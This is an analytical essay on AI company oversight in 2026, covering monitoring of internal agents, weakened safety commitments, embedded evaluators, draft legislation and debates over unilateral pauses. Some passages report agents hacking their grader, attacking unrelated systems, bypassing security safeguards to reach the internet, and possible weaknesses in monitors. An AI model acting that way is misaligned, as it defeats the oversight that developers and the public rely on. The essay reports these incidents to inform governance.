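Evidence about day-to-day monitoring is less reassuring. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic's August report disclosed "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources", according to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Pistillo and colleagues add that Anthropic's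 assessment of its monitoring covers only its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI monitors "most" settings in which it uses frontier models.

People review very little of what the agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work a week, and staff review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the flagging rate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which would mean staff review at most about one in a million. At OpenAI, monitors escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions for review.

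Reviewing a tiny share could be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the worst cases. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, and the companies have published little about how well their human reviewers perform. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the AI summaries of flagged transcripts or the human review that follows. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

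Even invited outsiders do not see everything. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version, and a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic gave to safety work was dropped partway through.

### What better reporting would make checkable

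Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body to set a common standard for reporting how much work, review and decision-making a company has handed to agents. Their most useful idea is to plant deliberate flaws in agents' work, such as a hidden security hole in code, and count how many get past the automated monitors and human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the result would probably overstate somewhat how many flaws the company normally catches. It would still be much better evidence than a company's statement that it monitors its agents.

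They would also measure how long a company takes to deal with a problem. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before the run was stopped. A sudden rise in flags could make such delays far longer. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

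The two proposals from April 2026 focus on what companies should report under existing laws. Charnock and colleagues' disclosure proposal defines an internally deployed model by the work it does, which includes AI research, producing training data and maintaining core infrastructure. A model that a company also sells would count if it did this work in-house. Meta's framework would exclude such a model because it limits internal deployment to models available only to Meta's own staff.

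They would have each company report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. They give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor its models for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

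The answer to the last question is a number, so a regulator could track it each quarter or compare it across companies. Several companies have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who could check the number by sampling recent changes and asking who reviewed each one. Outsiders could check the answer about capabilities later, by testing the model once the company released it. A written plan for responding to bad behaviour would let investigators compare what a company did after an incident with what it had promised.

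Delaney and colleagues ask for an argument as well as facts. Whenever a company begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to explain why doing so was safe. The report would cover two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the company would give evidence of means, motive and opportunity. For the first danger, evidence of means would include the model's skill at AI research. Evidence of motive would include its conduct in "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Evidence of opportunity would include the model's permissions and how closely the company monitors it.

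The company would report how many employees had each level of access, how it vetted them and how often they broke security rules. Delaney and colleagues propose that the company send this part to regulators confidentially, because a public account of the defences could help a malicious insider. An auditor could compare the access figures with the company's own records. The same report would serve for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code.

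Neither proposal gives anyone a new power to inspect a company. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks, but they think it would have little reason to, because regulators could later use the written record against it. That deterrent works only if regulators get evidence that contradicts the record, and internal use produces little evidence that outsiders can see. Written reports would be most useful if people with enough access also tested them.

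The timing of the reports would also matter. A company that reported only every 90 days could have started using a model like Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, just after sending a report, and not mentioned it to a regulator until late May. Delaney and colleagues' rule would have called for a report when internal use began, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

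## Have AI companies kept to the limits they proposed for the industry?

AI companies have kept some of the limits they proposed, but have tended to weaken or drop the ones that would slow their own research. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators in and did so about a month later. But it has removed its commitment to pause, and it now wants the law to impose a waiting period at least four times as long as the one it has adopted.

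### Breaches of the companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares that promise with what four of them did next. Gallagher's watchdog organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to these frameworks and breaches of them. The companies wrote these limits themselves, so they can hardly argue that a regulator misunderstood the technology.

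xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. The framework barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts as an agent. Whoever is right about the danger, xAI had found an exception to its rule within a week. The breach was also easy to spot, because the limit was a number and anyone could compare it with the score.

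The case against Google depends more on inference. Google had promised to run new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests and confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on it. That suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and Google may have tested the model properly without publishing the results.

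The allegation against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it also released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it could seriously help hackers. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

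OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

This summary of OpenAI's defence comes from its accuser and may be less persuasive than the original. But even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, the safeguards would depend on a measurement that the company couldn't reliably make, so a model might need them without anyone knowing. No independent body could settle the disagreement before the model's release, so OpenAI's own reading decided the matter.

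### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally contained what Gallagher considers the strongest safety commitment of any frontier company. Anthropic promised to put the matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a stated capability, regardless of what rival companies did. It removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026.

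Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This doesn't fully explain the change, because Anthropic also had competitors when it first made the promise. By 2026 its models were much more capable, so it was far more likely to have to keep the promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A pause would have been commercially devastating, so everyone involved in testing a model had a reason to hope it fell short of the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

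If he is right about the pressure, the old rule was undermining the measurement it relied on. Anthropic could have made the consequence of crossing a threshold milder, or let someone else decide whether a model had crossed it. It chose the milder consequence in February and gave outsiders much better access only in October. Removing the pause doesn't seem to have settled the matter, since METR still disagreed with Anthropic in November about whether Anthropic's models might have passed an early warning threshold.

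California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, did not prevent the change. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic met its requirement for a safety framework with a separate and much thinner document, the compliance framework that Nathan Calvin later criticised. Gallagher points out that the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where they had no legal force. Anthropic could therefore drop the pause a few weeks later without changing the document that California enforces.

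The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for training runs costing billions of dollars, would not tolerate a safety commitment that reduced their returns. They argued that even a well-intentioned company would have to behave like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier.

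OpenAI had given a nonprofit board control of the whole company, including the power to fire its chief executive, and Sam Altman had publicly cited that power as a safeguard against himself. In November 2023 the board used it, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had explained its decision badly, and the decision may have been a mistake, but the episode made it much harder to believe that the board could remove a chief executive whom staff and investors wanted to keep.

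### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026 Amodei argued that the industry had to slow down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

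His plan had three steps. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It couldn't have completed the other two without partners. But evaluators only check what a company does, and Anthropic had not yet committed to the parts of the plan that would slow AI down.

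Anthropic acted quickly on the part it had promised. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that by mid-October six METR staff had access comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several more.

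The new terms were an improvement on paper. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their October review of Anthropic's risk report before the announcement, when the company could still veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, came out in November under the new terms and was heavily redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

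The most likely explanation is that METR had seen far more this time, so there was more to redact. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose when a finding depended on redacted evidence, so Anthropic has done roughly what it said it would. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, which makes METR's independence important.

### OpenAI's smaller version

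Altman responded to Amodei's essay on September 12 by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. He promised "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's reporter found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

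The details come from the organisations' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Organisation | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six people for four months, with access limited to what the project needs |
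| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR can sample versions of a model from different stages of training, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

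However, these evaluators mostly can't follow a worrying lead from one project to another, as an employee could. METR's agreement, for example, would not let its staff investigate a problem they heard about in a different training run. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and other researchers have warned that the limits could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

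OpenAI measures the programme against a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which also signed the accord, says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Amodei has said the accord advocates steps similar to his own, but the pledge, as Anthropic summarises it, is much weaker than his proposal. A company could "partner with" an evaluator for six weeks on a single question, whereas ongoing access like an employee's has no fixed end and few restrictions.

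Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that OpenAI's agreements satisfy the accord, and is glad they exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. He notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge when it announced them. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access. As of early December, it has probably kept the promise it made at the White House but not Altman's public pledge.

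### The bill that Anthropic gave Congress

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The draft would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals, so it passes the coverage test. Critics objected that it would require too little of any of them.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds mirror California's, but there they help define the risks a company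 must plan for, while in Anthropic's draft they would limit when the government could step in. If an evaluator found that a model could help terrorists build a weapon over the next year, a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

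Outside evaluators would assess each company's models and practices for catastrophic risk. They would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the company under evaluation could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim contrasts this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by a Republican and a Democrat, which would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

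Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but leave child safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state laws should at least create federal rules that can be updated.

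Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act. It had good provisions on company security and addressed both models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

He thinks the weaknesses came from Anthropic's recent experience with an executive branch that had targeted it. He quotes Mowshowitz, who judged that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. The draft sought to restrain a hostile or careless Commerce Department, but it trusted evaluators who certify themselves and take the developer's money. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by contrast, distrusted companies and gave oversight to government. Neither proposal does well on the symmetry test, because each guards against only one side.

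Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism a few days after the leak in a statement that appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's existing policy proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. He said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that his team was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

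A month is a short time to turn an essay into a statute. But Mowshowitz objects that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept, and that lawmakers may treat the text as a starting point for negotiation. On that view, Anthropic asked Congress for something weaker than it asked the public for in the same few weeks.

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei took a much tougher position. He argued that the government should be able to block both the release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, and the passage that Lifland quotes doesn't mention imminence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also opposed any weakening of companies'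 liability for the harm they cause. The criticism in October may have pushed Anthropic towards these positions. Its next draft for Congress will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.

### Sixty days for the industry, fourteen for Anthropic

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October, in a public reply to Calvin. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was to delay the general release of its Mythos-class models, which it had in February 2026, until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

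Anthropic made a real sacrifice by going four months without general sales of its best models, which counts against the idea that it gives up only what has no value to it. But its own staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24. Most customers couldn't use the model during the delay, but the company's researchers could, and it could help them build the next one.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified government agency increase this substantially. He wants to stop "full" recursive self-improvement,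 in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. The rule would draw a line somewhere between that and the routine coding help that models have given for years.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day limit for itself. It applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and for those 14 days Anthropic won't use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and a first small step. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full.

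Anthropic has accepted a wait of 14 days, which is 23% of the 60 days or 16% of the 90 days that it wants the law to impose. That is still longer than the 24 hours it set aside in February to test Mythos Preview before wide internal use.

The wording gives Anthropic a good deal of discretion. The company decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at capabilities. If an agent repairs the software that prepares training data, for example, one manager might call it maintenance and another capabilities research. METR's team could help by checking what a new model did during its first two weeks. Anthropic can also end the experiment whenever it likes.

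Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much time these waits would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumed that companies would keep waiting throughout the period of rapid progress.

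Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model. It is shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

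Since both estimates come from one model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. They are more useful for comparing Amodei's proposal with his goal. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. On these figures, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, and Anthropic's 14 days about a tenth. The other four principles might add more, but Anthropic's voluntary version falls far short of the time Amodei thinks would help.

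Critics disagree about the value of the 14-day delay. Häggström compares the race to superintelligence to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland considers the delay "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique, but would prefer a longer one. Practice could matter a great deal if Congress later makes such delays compulsory, because someone will already have found the loopholes that need closing.

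In the same essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The postponement probably gains much less time than a two-week wait, though it sounds like a bigger concession. Lifland treats it as a six-week delay and estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

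OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second one, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The delay shows that OpenAI will interrupt training after a serious failure, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a limit when nothing has gone wrong.

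### What was asked and what was done

The table sorts these cases by whether each company kept its rule, weakened it, exempted itself or dropped it. Anthropic's 14 days is listed as "weakened", though none of the labels fits exactly. The label describes only the version the company follows itself, since Anthropic hasn't weakened the law it proposes and can't be exempt from it before it is passed. The OpenAI entries are provisional, because the company disputes the charge about GPT-5.3-Codex and may still expand its evaluators' access.

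| Company | What it proposed or promised | What it did itself | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Deploy no model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% | Exempted that model |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment for models rated "High" | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that might not appear to meet the standard | Weakened by interpretation, if the critics are right |
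| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards lag behind capabilities | Removed the commitment in February 2026 | Dropped |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Gave a METR team employee-like access in October 2026 | Kept, with heavy redactions |
| OpenAI | Employee-level access for evaluators | Signed four agreements with limited access | Weakened so far |
| Anthropic | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Adopted 14 days as an experiment | Weakened for itself, kept as a proposal |
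| Anthropic | Government action to pace the frontier | Gave Congress a draft bill without its pacing ideas | Weakened in the draft, restored in the November essay |

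## Should a company bind itself when its rivals do not?

A developer that wants the whole industry to slow down can slow down first, but it may lose ground if nobody follows. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier. A month earlier, Anthropic had warned that a unilateral slowdown could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

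In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or slows its frontier work without a matching promise from its rivals. Whether this makes sense depends largely on how the rivals would react, as a simple game with invented numbers shows.

### Two games with different answers

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Success is worth 100 points in total, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If they make the same choice, they split the points evenly. If only one races, it gets 80 points and the other gets 20.

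The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. A company's expected payoff is its share of the points multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. So a lone racer expects 80 × 0.75 = 60 points, and its slower rival expects 20 × 0.75 = 15. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 45, 45 | 15, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 15 | 30, 30 |

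A gets more points by racing, whether B slows down (60 rather than 45) or races (30 rather than 15). The same is true for B, so both race and get 30 points, although each would have got 45 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose everything else stays the same but racing is more dangerous, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if one company races and 60% if both do.

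| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 45, 45 | 10, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to slow down if the other does. A's best choice is now to copy B. If both are slowing down, or both are racing, neither has a reason to change. If they must choose at the same time, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

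Going first removes that uncertainty. In the assurance game, if A stops publicly and B can see that A won't soon restart, B will also slow down, and A ends up 25 points better off than if both had raced. In the prisoner's dilemma, B keeps racing and A loses 15 points. A company that doesn't know which game it is in should therefore stop for good only if it puts the chance of an assurance game above 37.5%.

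A short trial is a much better bet. Suppose A stops for a tenth of the race, then restarts if B has not followed, and that payoffs build up evenly over time. A would lose only 1.5 points in the prisoner's dilemma and could still gain 21.5 in the assurance game, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of an assurance game is above about 7%. However, assuming that payoffs build up evenly favors the trial, because a company that is only a few weeks ahead could lose its lead permanently in a two-month trial.

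The threat to restart can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. If B races throughout A's trial and A then restarts, B averages 33 points, which is less than the 45 it would get by slowing down with A. B might still agree to slow down and then cheat in secret. On these numbers, B gains by cheating if A takes more than half of the remaining race to notice, so A needs a reliable way to see what B is doing.

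A law could also make slowing down the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other company did, if it carried a penalty of more than 15 points for racing. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that it would not follow alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is consistent with its request for a legal minimum of 60 days if it believes that its rivals would race ahead.

These payoffs measure only what each company gets. A developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would slow down alone in both games, on the assumption that one racer is less dangerous than two. Opponents of unilateral pauses tend to reject that assumption because they think a race without its most careful competitor would be more dangerous.

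### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the AI safety community, started the main debate on October 31, 2026, with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). It criticised a position he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He describes its supporters as believing that, whether or not rivals would keep racing, AI companies worried about safety must stop now, their employees should quit even if they do safety research, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress.

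Alexander compares two broader plans. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, to work out how to make advanced AI safe. Plan C is a fallback for a world that can't agree to pause. The most careful companies would stay ahead for now, then pause together shortly before superintelligence, for as long as their joint lead lasted. They would use that time for safety research, with the help of very advanced AI, and release a system just before a less careful rival caught up.

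He prefers Plan A but doesn't want to rely on it alone. A careful company that stops today loses the lead that Plan C requires, and if its safety researchers quit, it will have a weaker team in the critical months. He objects to giving up that fallback for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a more economic argument for the same conclusion. Safety measures such as extra monitoring or delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he sees less urgency than most people in this debate. Mechanize, which was recruiting software engineers, sponsored his post, though he says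 his views are independent of the company.

Plan C's main weakness is that the lead may be very short. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, argues that Anthropic is already following roughly this plan and will probably have less than a month of lead to use. That would leave very little time for research, whereas a global pause might allow decades. Alexander's own examples are leads of two and six months. He admits that the plan is dangerous and defends it only as the best one available if nobody can arrange a global pause in time.

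### Pausing with a way back

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier company announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities. The company would move the staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. If its pause didn't lead others to pause, it would resume training.

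The company would also define the pause itself by naming the teams and training runs that will stop, whereas an agreement between companies has to fit several different organisations. It could later work with other companies and governments on a stricter definition. Irving's plan resembles the trial in the game above. It avoids the worst result of a permanent pause, in which a careful company falls behind for good and gains nothing.

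Irving argues that promising "we will pause if our rivals do" isn't simply easier for a company than pausing outright. A company may seem more likely to make the promise because it doesn't have to do anything until its rivals act. But to keep the promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and companies don't usually make large decisions on that kind of evidence.

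Events in 2026 show how hard it would be to tell whether a rival had paused. If Anthropic had promised to pause whenever OpenAI did, someone would have had to decide whether OpenAI's training delay in September, which followed a security failure, was a pause or a repair. Anthropic's postponement of its next model would have raised a similar question for OpenAI. An order to stop a company's own training runs is much easier to interpret.

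Irving's plan has a milder version of this problem, because the company must eventually judge whether anyone has followed its example. It would be losing money while it waited, so its managers would be tempted to conclude too soon that nobody had. Karnofsky described similar pressure under Anthropic's old promise to pause. A company could reduce the temptation by announcing in advance how long it would wait and what would count as following.

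### Replies from Mowshowitz and Buterin

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so much of the chance of success lies with Plan C. He agrees that the world should prepare for both plans, but says one person or group needn't do both. He thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably help Plan C too, though he is unsure, and that more extreme calls could harm it.

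They also disagree about whether resigning in protest does any good. Jacob Coxon announced on September 9, 2026, that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk then surged. Amodei published his call for a slowdown three days after Coxon's announcement. The timing supports Mowshowitz's view that resignations can work, but Amodei's essay also drew a lot of attention, and he gave other reasons for writing it, including an attack by a swarm of AI agents. We also can't infer from one famous resignation what would happen if dozens of safety researchers left quietly.

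Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it is equivalent to openly racing for dominance, because a company decides that it is one of the good ones and so must build dangerous AI before anyone else. He applies a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. The world would be worse if every developer considered itself the responsible one and sped up.

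He takes the standard from Alexander's earlier writing, which praised "asymmetric weapons", methods such as logical argument that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence doesn't meet that standard, and Plan C looks more like violence because a reckless company that sincerely believes in its own virtue can follow it just as well as a careful one. The plan does badly on the symmetry test for the same reason, since it relies on the leading company being more trustworthy than the rivals that company wants to restrain.

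Alexander replied that he had repeatedly named a mutual pause that includes governments as his first choice, and a pause among the most careful companies as his second. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander opposes war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

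Pace answers with different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The two sets of comparisons differ on whether anyone can stop both sides. Ukraine has no higher authority to appeal to, so its surrender would only help the invader. Mexico's government could disarm both groups, which makes the second militia an extra danger. AI companies within one country are closer to Pace's case, because their government can restrain all of them. Companies in rival countries are closer to Alexander's, at least until their governments reach an agreement. Buterin is right that Plan C looks like ordinary racing until its final months,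 so much depends on whether a company would stop then. Anthropic removed its own promise to pause, which is a reason to doubt that a company would.

### Leading by example from the front

Amodei has a different reason for staying in the race, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a leading company raises the standard for the whole industry if it shows that it can build AI responsibly. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted in October, Amodei said this works far better when the company is at the frontier. Rivals can't easily dismiss a safeguard as impractical when a successful competitor already uses it, and companies can begin to compete on safety. CA23, who criticises Anthropic's strategy overall, thinks the company has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices and that commercial success gives it more influence over policy.

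The strategy is more convincing for safeguards than for speed. A rival can copy a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons and remain just as competitive, but if it copies a slowdown, it gives up the advantage it would gain by continuing. Staying at the frontier also requires the behaviour that critics object to. Calvin's list of complaints included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown.

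The costly safety decisions he lists are some evidence that Anthropic is sincere. Mowshowitz agrees that the cost was substantial, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases. Those cases are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up by choice.

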